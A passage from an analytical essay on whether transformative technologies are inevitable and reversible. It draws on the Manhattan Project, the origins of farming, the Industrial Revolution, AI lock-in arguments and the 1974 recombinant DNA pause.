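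In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a Soviet one.

Szilard was meanwhile trying to speed up his own side's work. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, warning that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The government promised $6,000 for graphite, but by Szilard's account nobody in the United States did any chain-reaction experiments between June 1939 and the following spring. In February 1940 Szilard, who had strongly advocated secrecy, sent a journal a paper on how to build a reactor. With Einstein's help, he then used the threat of publishing it to press the government to act.

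Germany and the United States made opposite forecasts about the atomic bomb in 1942. German army officials concluded that nobody could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and in June Werner Heisenberg gave the armaments minister, Albert Speer, little reason to think otherwise. Germany kept only a modest research programme. That same month, Roosevelt approved construction on an industrial scale. The Manhattan Project cost about two billion dollars, roughly a thousand times what Germany spent. Each government's forecast came true in its own country, partly because the government had acted on it, although Germany was poorer and under bombardment and might have failed even if it had tried.

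The belief that the war would produce an atomic bomb came true largely because people feared, wrongly, that Germany was close to building one. It is hard to imagine a peacetime Congress paying for the Manhattan Project in 1942, so the fear probably brought the weapon forward by years, though it may not have changed whether anyone would ever build one.

The fear was reasonable at first. Biggs observes that people act on doubtful beliefs when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other and waiting is dangerous. A depositor who withdraws her savings from a sound bank loses very little, but one who trusts a failing bank may lose everything. Physicists who had fled Hitler reasoned similarly, and they could not see inside German laboratories. This reasoning gets weaker as evidence comes in, but the project continued undiminished.

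### Joseph Rotblat's departure

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944, hoping that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using his own. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay on leaving the project, Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Writing four decades later, Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words. But Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start.

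Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, but he stayed. He had also begun to think that the Germans could hardly be ahead if the Americans, with all their resources, needed so long. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him explaining that he kept working because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut.

Late in 1944 an American intelligence team called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. In The New York Review of Books, a writer who had corresponded with Rotblat reports that he heard the news from James Chadwick, the head of the British team, and that it led him to ask to leave. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The writer knew of no other scientist who had done the same.

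The authorities made it difficult for Rotblat to leave. The security chief showed Chadwick a thick file of claims that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could disprove the details, and the chief admitted the file was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. His colleagues therefore never heard his real reason, which might have led some of them to reconsider.

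Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed, both before he announced his decision to leave and many times after the war. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. Those who gave it wanted to know whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once the German danger had passed, but feared that taking a stand would harm their careers. Rotblat considered all these scientists part of a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

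None of these reasons depends on Germany building a bomb. Fear of Germany had brought many of the scientists to Los Alamos, but by late 1944 they had a nearly finished bomb, a second enemy and careers to protect. Niels Bohr had already told Rotblat he expected a nuclear arms race between East and West. The Americans had started out racing a German program that made little progress, and they ended up with a real rival in the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies at Los Alamos.

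### Inevitability in the debate over AI

Much of the confidence that powerful AI is coming rests on trends like Moore's law. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the computing power used to train it, are this generation's version of Moore's law. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace such reasoning to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal output. In 1909 Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

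Fisher and Severini divide the debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it. They argue that the two camps differ on three questions that technical knowledge alone cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological growth will accelerate, stay steady or stall. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that every technology levels off, but thinks that new ones take over and keep overall growth exponential. His critic Theodore Modis expects the whole process to level off. Modis's method has also produced a poor forecast. In 2005 he estimated that internet use in the United States would settle at around 72 per cent of the population, and it has since passed 90 per cent.

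AI has advanced a great deal since Fisher and Severini wrote, and some of the doubts they report about its abilities now look weak, but their point about competition doesn't depend on those doubts. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that the advantage of being first would drive people to build superintelligent machines. Fisher and Severini conclude that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The race models in the previous section assume that competitors want to win, and Fisher and Severini offer an explanation of why they do.

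Belief may also affect what legislators attempt. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony by theme. She counts ten witnesses from the technology industry, but gives the total as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it for the sake of American values.

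William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement. Two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter calling for the pause. Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to treat slowing AI as impossible, and that the senators therefore considered only milder rules.

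Her quotations show that senators and executives talked alike, but not that the senators learned to talk this way from the executives. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Blumenthal's complaint that the gold rush had no sheriff can also be read as a call for regulation. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that developers of advanced models should need a licence from an independent body. He evidently wanted strong regulation even though he believed a pause was out of reach, but that belief may well have stopped him from working for a pause.

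Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony, because companies described AI as unstoppable but also said strict rules would stifle it. A company could reply that strict American rules would only move the work to other countries. That reply is consistent, but it relies on competition between countries rather than on the technology itself, and a treaty might address that competition.

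Other critics think that talk of inevitability gives the companies authority. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman places AI after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up decades of disputed research and investment as "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that such writing makes choices by particular firms look like the course of history. It also makes the firms seem indispensable, because the only future it presents is one they build. Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett acknowledges studying how they persuade, not whether they succeed. But investors, recruits and regulators are likely readers, and a company gains if any of them believes its product is inevitable.

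Governments talk this way as well as companies. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study of policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany, in which all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. According to the study, such promises commit the people who make them, because money already spent has to earn a return. *The Stories We Govern By* also finds determinism among people who warn of extinction, and uses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as its example. That description fits some of them poorly, since the institute wants governments to be able to switch AI development off. People who warn that a disaster will follow unless someone acts are trying to prevent it.

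### Excuses and wasted effort

Drago objects to the belief in inevitability mainly because people use it as an excuse. He coined the word "technocalvinism" for the belief that the course of technology is preordained, "leaving you blameless for your actions". The name refers to John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born whom he will save, yet preached constantly to convert them. Karl Marx likewise called revolution a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to help start one. Biggs thinks such theories are powerful because they describe an outcome as both certain and good, which gives their followers both confidence and a cause.

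Even if the outcome were certain, that would not excuse taking part in it. A person who joins a crowd in looting a shop has still stolen something, even if the others would have emptied the shelves by morning. Rotblat left the bomb project because the reason that had justified his own part in it was gone, though he did not expect the project to end when he left. The argument that someone will do it anyway can also obscure a choice about who does it and how, as it did in Altman's 2015 email proposing a rival to Google.

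Dafoe warns of the opposite mistake, though he was addressing constructivists in general and not Drago. People who overestimate what they can change may spend years on a hopeless cause when the same effort elsewhere could have had a lasting effect.

Drago is talking about who deserves blame and Dafoe about where effort is useful, so both can be right. But campaigners who wrongly believe they can stop a technology will learn something when they fail, while people who wrongly believe they can't will not try, and the technology's arrival will seem to confirm their belief. This is a reason to make some attempts even when the odds look poor, provided that the resources they take would be an acceptable loss.

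### Telling a correct forecast from a self-fulfilling one

To decide which kind of forecast we have, Biggs asks whether the outcome would have changed if people had believed something else. Medical researchers can test this directly by giving a painkiller openly to one group of patients and secretly, through a drip, to another. The difference in pain between the groups is the effect of belief. No one can run such an experiment on a technological transformation, but historians can check whether conditions that existed before the belief spread already predicted the outcome.

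Research by economic historians casts doubt on Merton's parable, in which a rumor ruins a sound bank. In the Chicago panic of 1932, where the parable is set, the banks that failed were already in worse condition than those that survived. Biggs finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks, partly because large depositors knew which banks were sound. Runs did force some healthy banks to close temporarily, but whether a bank reopened depended mostly on its finances. One study Biggs cites estimates that deposit insurance, which gave people less reason to panic, halved the number of suspensions caused by runs in the 1920s.

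For AI, the early evidence suggests that the prediction was not self-fulfilling. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards made for video games to train the neural network that convinced much of the field that the method worked. Hardly any investors believed in the method beforehand, but the researchers did, and they needed very little money. By contrast, developers can train today's leading models only if investors expect success and pay in advance.

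A steady trend cannot show whether belief in a technology's progress helped cause it. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, with no obvious jump after ChatGPT changed public expectations in late 2022. But as with Moore's law, people had to spend more and more to sustain that growth, and belief may have encouraged that spending. An early forecast that came close also does little to answer the question if the forecaster was working to make it true. In 2011, for example, Shane Legg gave even odds that human-level AI would exist by 2028, while working at DeepMind to build it.

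Better evidence would come from a change in belief or money that had nothing to do with AI. Suppose that a financial crisis halved spending on AI for several years. If models kept improving at nearly the same rate, the forecasters would have been right that progress depended little on people believing in it. Investors' expectations would have been driving much of the progress if it slowed roughly in line with spending. Researchers would have to allow for chips that companies had already bought and for cheaper training methods, either of which could sustain progress for a year or two after the cut.

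## How a change becomes irreversible

A fall in investment could slow AI progress without undoing what people had already built around AI. Whether a society can return to its old ways depends on how much else has changed since it left them. The longest records of this come from the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) calls both the closest parallels to a world where AI has replaced human labour in most fields.

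### Foragers who planted a little

About 14,000 years ago, foragers in what is now western Syria sometimes cut wild cereals with sickles. According to *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)*, sickles played only a minor part in their flexible plant gathering, and the foragers probably also plucked the ears by hand. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes the move from gathering to growing crops as a series of small steps that each gave people a little more control over plants they already ate.

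The ears of wild barley break apart when ripe and scatter their seed, whereas domesticated barley holds its grain until someone threshes it. *Barley (Hordeum vulgare) in the Okhotsk culture (5th–10th century AD)* reports that this trait took several thousand years to become universal in cultivated barley, and that it spread in parallel through farming communities across the Fertile Crescent in south-west Asia. Barley that keeps its grain cannot easily sow itself, so the crop came to depend on farmers. Over the same period, farmers were coming to rely on barley.

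Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated that farming returned 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work and foraging 1,662, so farmers got about 63 per cent as much. This counts against the obvious explanation for why people took up farming, which is that it gave them more food for less work. The figures come from recent foragers and from farmers who used only hand tools. They count all the hours each group worked, including the time farmers spent grinding grain and growing the part of the crop that they kept for seed or lost in storage.

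Farming looks slightly worse still, at 58 or 59 per cent, once Bowles allows for risk and the wait between sowing and eating. He assumes that farmers live on two crops and foragers on nine species of plants and animals, all equally unreliable. The uncertainty is as bad for farmers as losing 8 per cent of their food, and for foragers as losing only 2 per cent.

Recent people are an imperfect stand-in for those of 12,000 years ago, but most of the errors Bowles lists make farming look better than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and far better crops, and they have pushed foragers off the richest land. The size of the gap between foraging and farming returns is less certain, because returns varied widely among foraging groups. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear less than 1 per cent of the time according to one of his statistical tests, and almost 8 per cent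 of the time according to another.

Bowles can still explain why a forager would plant something. The forager compares an hour of gardening with her worst hour of foraging, not her average one. Suppose her best hours bring in 2,500 kilocalories and her worst 700. A garden that returns 1,000 an hour beats her worst hours, so she plants one and stops collecting the least rewarding foods. Every household in a valley could do the same without intending to give up foraging.

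But this reasoning should also have stopped them from going much further. A family that has dropped its worst foraging has only the best left, and would lose food by replacing that with more fields. Bowles therefore thinks that only a few groups, in places where farming was unusually good or wild food unusually scarce, came to depend on crops because farming was more productive. Those groups then grew faster than their neighbours, because parents who stayed in one place could raise more children than parents who were always moving camp. Farmers also had livestock and stored grain to defend, which may have led them to invest in weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* describes a later paper that also concludes that farming could emerge without being more productive than foraging.

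### How population growth closed the way back

Farming produced less food per hour of work but more per hectare, and the number of people a territory can feed matters most when groups compete for land. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue that nobody could have developed farming in the last ice age, when the climate could change sharply within a decade or two and the air held less of the carbon dioxide that plants need. They think farming was compulsory in the long run in the stable climate of the past 11,600 years. A group that gets more food from its land can buy out, convert or drive away a smaller group. Farmers also hunt, which uses up the game their foraging neighbours rely on. Richerson and colleagues call this process a competitive ratchet, an example of the military and economic pressure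 that Dafoe describes.

They use a standard equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the number of people, K is the number the land can feed, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. If r is 1 per cent a year, a population that starts at 1 per cent of K will reach 99 per cent of K in about 920 years. If an invention then doubles the food supply, K doubles too, and the population will reach 99 per cent of the new K in about 460 years.

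The same equation gives a rough idea of how long people could still have changed their minds. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, and the 100 people who live there take up farming. If r is 1 per cent, the valley will have 200 people after 81 years, and half of them would have to leave or starve if everyone went back to foraging. After about 440 years it will have 900. If r is 0.1 per cent, the population will take ten times as long to reach each size, and hardly anyone would notice the growth within a lifetime. In either case, each family decides only how many children to raise.

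The Polynesian settlement of Hawaii and New Zealand comes close to testing this explanation. The settlers came from farming societies, but Richerson and colleagues note that when they reached these uninhabited islands, they went back largely to foraging for a few centuries while their numbers grew. Many tropical crops also did badly in New Zealand's colder climate, but that cannot explain the change in Hawaii.

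### The case for a slow and reversible change

In *How to change the course of human history*, the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject the usual story of an agricultural revolution and deny that farming was an irreversible threshold. Scheidel (2022) lists their main evidence in *Resetting History's Dial?*, a critical review of their book *The Dawn of Everything*. The change from the first cultivation to full reliance on crops took about 3,000 years in northern China, 3,000 or 4,000 in the Middle East and 5,000 in Mexico. In the meantime, people combined small-scale farming with hunting, fishing and gathering. The book calls moving freely in and out of farming "play farming" (quoted in The Immanent Frame).

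In *Unfreezing the ice age*, Graeber and Wengrow (2021) give the Nambikwara of Brazil as an example of people who moved in and out of farming each year. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described them in 1944 as gardening in hilltop villages during the rainy season and foraging in small bands for the rest of the year. Graeber and Wengrow acknowledge that the Nambikwara traded with farmers and townspeople, so they are weak evidence about prehistory. The people who built Stonehenge are a better example. In *The Dawn of Everything*, Graeber and Wengrow argue that the people of Britain had by then largely replaced cereals with gathered hazelnuts, though they kept their cattle and pigs. Richerson and colleagues also identify places where farmers went back to foraging, including southern Sweden and part of the Great Basin in western North America, but consider such reversals rare.

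Scheidel accepts that the transition to farming was slow and partly reversible, but still calls it "a trap". He argues that the long-run result was the same, because farming had spread almost everywhere by 2,500 years ago and eventually allowed the human population to grow about a thousandfold.

The two sides are largely describing different things. One village could leave farming as long as there was enough wild food nearby, but a whole region could not once farmers had filled it. An essay in *Material conditions and human freedom* (Rossi, de Dijn and colleagues, 2024), an exchange between Wengrow and several critics, describes people as making their own history in circumstances that other people chose. That fits a band of foragers whose neighbours had cleared the forest. Graeber and Wengrow are right that planting the first seed committed people to very little. For about a hundred generations,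 people could have turned back without losing much. But they would have had to know where farming was leading and persuade every group that might have taken their land to turn back too.

### What ten origins and one origin can show

Richerson and colleagues count about ten independent origins of farming, while Graeber and Wengrow count 15 to 20 separate regions where it began. People in the best-known centres domesticated different local plants and had no farming neighbours to copy. Western North America and Australia are the largest regions with a suitable climate where most people had not taken up farming when Europeans arrived.

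Such a record is good evidence of how probable farming was. If twelve regions were suitable and each had a 30 per cent chance of developing farming on its own, the chance that ten or more would do so is about 1 in 5,000. If each had an 80 per cent chance, it would be 56 per cent. Farming therefore looks like the probable result wherever the conditions were right. The calculation is rough, because many regions acquired farming from their neighbours before they had time to develop it themselves.

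The ten cases also share a cause. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, a study of seasons and the invention of farming, points out that farming appeared on several continents soon after the ice age, which suggests that the global climate was a key factor. The climate gave people everywhere a similar opportunity, and people in each centre responded to it separately. We can therefore infer how people tend to respond to a stable, warm climate, but not what they would have done in a different one.

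The societies that followed the start of farming differed more. Graeber and Wengrow stress that no region went in a straight line from growing food to forming a state. Scheidel replies that early large states all arose in regions where people had domesticated crops early. Where such states did not arise, the local crops were low-yielding or hard to store, like the yams and taro of New Guinea. The ten origins of farming are good evidence that it would arrive, but weaker evidence about the kind of society it would bring.

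Industrialisation began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and other countries then copied it. Its start there by 1800 would be unsurprising if the chance had been 80 per cent, and not very surprising if the chance had been 30 per cent. We also cannot count France or China as places where industrialisation failed to start, because the British example reached them before anyone could learn what they would have done without it.

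### Prices, ideas and luck in the Industrial Revolution

The economic historian Robert Allen attributes Britain's lead to high wages and cheap coal. At those prices, a machine that saved labour by using more energy or equipment was worth buying in Britain before it was elsewhere. His best-known example is the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once. He estimated that a jenny earned its buyer about 38 per cent a year in Britain and 2.5 per cent in France, and lost money in India. Jane Humphries, a historian of women's and children's work, objects that most spinners were poorly paid women and children, so men's high wages are a poor measure of what a jenny saved.

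Joel Mokyr puts more weight on ideas. He argues that earlier societies' bursts of invention died out partly because craftsmen knew that a technique worked without knowing why. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, European scholars and craftsmen began to exchange what they knew, believing that knowledge of nature should improve production. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, for example, used atmospheric pressure, which natural philosophers had discovered only in the previous century. On this view, cheap coal would not have been enough, since people had lived near coal for thousands of years.

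Nicholas Crafts argued in 1977 that the question of why Britain industrialised first might have no good answer. Invention involves luck, so Britain may have come first without having been the likeliest country to do so. Even if Britain had a 60 per cent chance of industrialising before France, France would have come first in two histories out of five, and scholars there would now be explaining why its lead was inevitable.

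These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because Crafts is explaining where industrialisation happened and Mokyr mostly why growth lasted. But they have different implications for inevitability. If Allen is right, entrepreneurs would probably have built similar machines wherever labour became expensive enough and fuel cheap enough. If Mokyr is right, industrialisation depended on an intellectual culture that might never have developed, or might have collapsed. One case cannot settle the question, though how quickly other countries copied Britain suggests that industrialising first was much harder than following.

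Industrialisation became irreversible more quickly than farming had. England had about 5.8 million people in 1751 and almost 17 million a century later, and they increasingly relied on coal, factory wages and imported food. In the twentieth century farmers came to depend on synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make from natural gas. Common estimates are that 40 to 50 per cent of the people alive today depend on this fertiliser for their food, so returning the whole world to the farming of 1750 would cause a famine.

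### Laws that changed industrial society

Industrialization did not make most workers better off at first. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites Allen's finding that real wages stagnated while output per worker rose, and kept pace with it only after the mid-nineteenth century. Hand-loom weavers in Manchester worked up to 18 hours a day for collapsing pay as machines took over their trade. Crafts found that steam did little for Britain's productivity before 1830, because the industries that used it were still a small part of the economy.

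Parliament began to regulate the mills while they were still spreading. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and sent inspectors to enforce the rules. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior warned against shortening the working day further, calculating that mill owners earned their whole net profit in the last hour. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Even so, British mills used nearly twice as much raw cotton in 1860 as in 1850.

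The laws may deserve only part of the credit. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli has argued that child labour was already declining as families grew richer and new machines needed fewer children. But the growth of the cotton industry disproves Senior's prediction. Manufacturers could afford a much shorter working day than they had said, which Parliament would not have learned if it had believed them.

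The abolition of slavery was a far greater change. Much of the cotton in British mills came from plantations in the American South. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 made this cotton much cheaper to clean, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. For decades, industrialisation expanded slavery. Yet Britain passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire, and the United States abolished it in 1865, after a civil war. The mills turned out not to need slavery for their cotton, since by 1880 the South was growing more of it than before the war. Many of the growers were former slaves who now worked as sharecroppers, legally free but often under harsh terms.

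### What someone could have done in 1750

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, asked what this meant for people who want to influence AI. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for 80,000 Hours, he imagined someone in 1750 who knew industrialisation was coming and wanted it to go well for people living in 2000 or later. He thought it was unclear what that person should do, and even less clear what someone should have done when farming began.

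He is pessimistic for several reasons. One person, or even a large organisation, might have been too weak to change the institutions that mattered. Someone who had an effect might not have been able to tell whether it would be good two centuries later. Some people also live too early to help at all. For example, an ancient Greek who noticed that certain fish give electric shocks could not have done much about the power stations of the nineteenth century.

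Garfinkel suggested some replies but did not find them very convincing. A person in 1750 might have had a view about which country should lead, since industrialisation made Britain dominant for a time, but that dominance had largely faded 200 years later. They might also have helped new techniques spread faster, if they believed that economic growth does lasting good. Later in the interview he pointed out that some political decisions do last. The choices made in the American constitution in the 1780s still affect politics in the United States and in countries that copied it.

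Some people who were alive in 1750 changed industrial society. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia, began teaching Black pupils at his home that year and later wrote several books against the slave trade. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a student at Cambridge, found one of them while preparing an essay for a university prize. Two years later Clarkson helped form the committee that led the British campaign against the trade, which Parliament banned in 1807.

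Benezet could oppose slavery without foreseeing steam engines or cotton mills, because he already knew it was wrong. Anyone who knew that industry was coming would have had another reason to help him, since demand for cotton was about to make slavery far more profitable. This only partly answers Garfinkel. We remember Benezet because others succeeded after him, and many reformers of his generation achieved nothing lasting. He also had no influence on when industrialisation came or on the pollution it caused. But his example shows that a person can improve the result of a transformation by opposing a known wrong that the transformation is likely to enlarge.

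Kishtainy adds that governments today have tools for steering technology that early nineteenth-century governments lacked. Scholars he cites recommend developing AI that creates work for people, for example in education and health, where it could help staff adapt lessons and treatment to each pupil or patient.

### What could hold people to AI

Population growth kept people farming because each family added to it for its own reasons, and nobody could reverse it without letting people starve. Nothing yet makes AI as hard to give up, but several developments could have a similar effect.

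Money is the most visible thing that makes a change hard to reverse. In November 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and that he expected its yearly revenue to pass $20 billion. Such commitments give a company a strong reason to sell as much AI as it can, and give its lenders and suppliers a reason to help. But people can still cancel plans. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030, which is roughly a third less per year.

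Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was only partly reversible. Parliament authorised thousands of miles of track, then share prices collapsed and promoters never built about a third of it. Investors lost a great deal of money, but the finished lines stayed in use and the country came to rely on them. Data centres would probably be easier to abandon than railways, because their chips need replacing after several years. People can therefore still reverse the spending on them, though doing so would involve a painful crash.

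Daily dependence is harder to measure, but there is some evidence from Italy, where OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that get around such blocks, so part of the recovery may have come from programmers regaining access. The programmers had had ChatGPT for only four months and still knew how to work without it. A similar block would probably do more damage now that companies have reorganised work around AI agents, but they could still recover if enough of their staff remembered the old methods.

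People may lose the skills they would need to go back to working without a technology. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Still, the result suggests that experienced people can lose some of their skill within months.

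A profession takes much longer to lose its skills altogether. Suppose specialists work for 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and employers stop training new ones. After 20 years half will still be there to teach, and after 40 there will be none. A country would therefore have decades to resume training, though it would need to pay people to learn work that machines did more cheaply. Recruitment shows early signs of weakening. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in August 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Other economists have attributed much of the decline to higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic.

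### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes a deeper kind of lock-in. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a ruler who impoverishes or enrages the whole population becomes weaker. If AI does all of this work more cheaply, these institutions no longer need people and lose one of their main reasons to treat them well.

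Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any AI seizing power or disobeying its owner. A company replaces its managers with AI because its rivals have, and a ministry automates its offices to save money. Machines also change the culture by producing more of what people read and watch. Each change makes the next harder to resist, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence governments that no longer depend on people's taxes. People might eventually want to reverse the process, but they could no longer force a reversal by withholding work, taxes or military service. This differs from the farming example, where people could not go back because too many of them would have starved.

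Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps long before the technology was powerful enough to displace them. Their reactions could slow the process, reverse it or lead different countries in different directions.

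The factory laws support Jedlička, since workers and reformers organised against the mills and won. But the workers had some power because the mills could not run without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a similar campaign would lose power as the need for it grew, so its success would depend on how early it began. Kishtainy's point that much of the economy is physical work, such as cutting hair and soothing crying toddlers, is a reason to expect more time. But a government could lose most of its wage-tax revenue while people were still doing those jobs.

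Oil states are the closest thing to evidence. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future government living on AI revenue to rulers who live on oil and have little need to invest in their people. Many oil-rich countries are autocracies, but Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it remains one. It has put much of the revenue into a public fund. Norway is an imperfect test because it still needs its workers and taxes them heavily, but it suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives.

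Governments still depend on people. In rich countries, taxes on personal income, payrolls and consumption supply about four fifths of tax revenue. Voters can therefore still limit how much of the state or the economy they hand over to machines, and can decide who will own the machines and how to tax them. If the share of revenue from these taxes fell steadily and taxes on the profits of a few AI companies made up the difference, that would be a warning that voters were losing this power.

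## Technologies that were stopped, delayed or redirected

Voters can limit a technology only if a society is able to refuse something useful. People never build most of the things they could, such as a machine that spreads caviar on roads, an example from *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Sam Altman's 2019 remark to the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible" is therefore false if taken literally, and Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, quotes it in order to reject it. The claim is more interesting when it concerns technologies that would bring somebody a large benefit. People have held back several of those, for periods ranging from seven months to several decades.

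### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her teacher Robert Pollack urged Berg to stop it in case the bacteria spread a cancer gene among people. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone frog genes in *E. coli*. Mertz's decision kept a tumour virus out of the bacteria, but it can hardly have delayed the cloning of animal genes by more than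 two years.

Experiments like these worried other biologists too. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work. One was giving bacteria types of antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other was joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but all observed the pause. No law required it. The field was small, and anyone who broke the pause would have had to publish the results to get credit.

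The pause lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume most of the work behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) lists the experiments that should still be deferred, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

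The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed stricter controls, but none became law. The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. It relaxed them within a few years, as experience suggested that the dangers were small.

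Commercial interest was already growing during the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, although Cohen and Boyer, the named inventors, had both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Early the next year, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher's colleagues kept working with the bacteria after discovering the breach and destroyed them later. American regulators approved human insulin from genetically engineered bacteria in 1982.

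James Watson, who had also signed the letter, later called the pause "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. But scientists gave up little, only a few kinds of experiment for seven months, and the letter itself had called for the conference that would decide when to resume. The episode shows that a small profession can stop quickly when its leaders ask, but not that the same people would have given up using the technique to make insulin.

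### Cloned and gene-edited children

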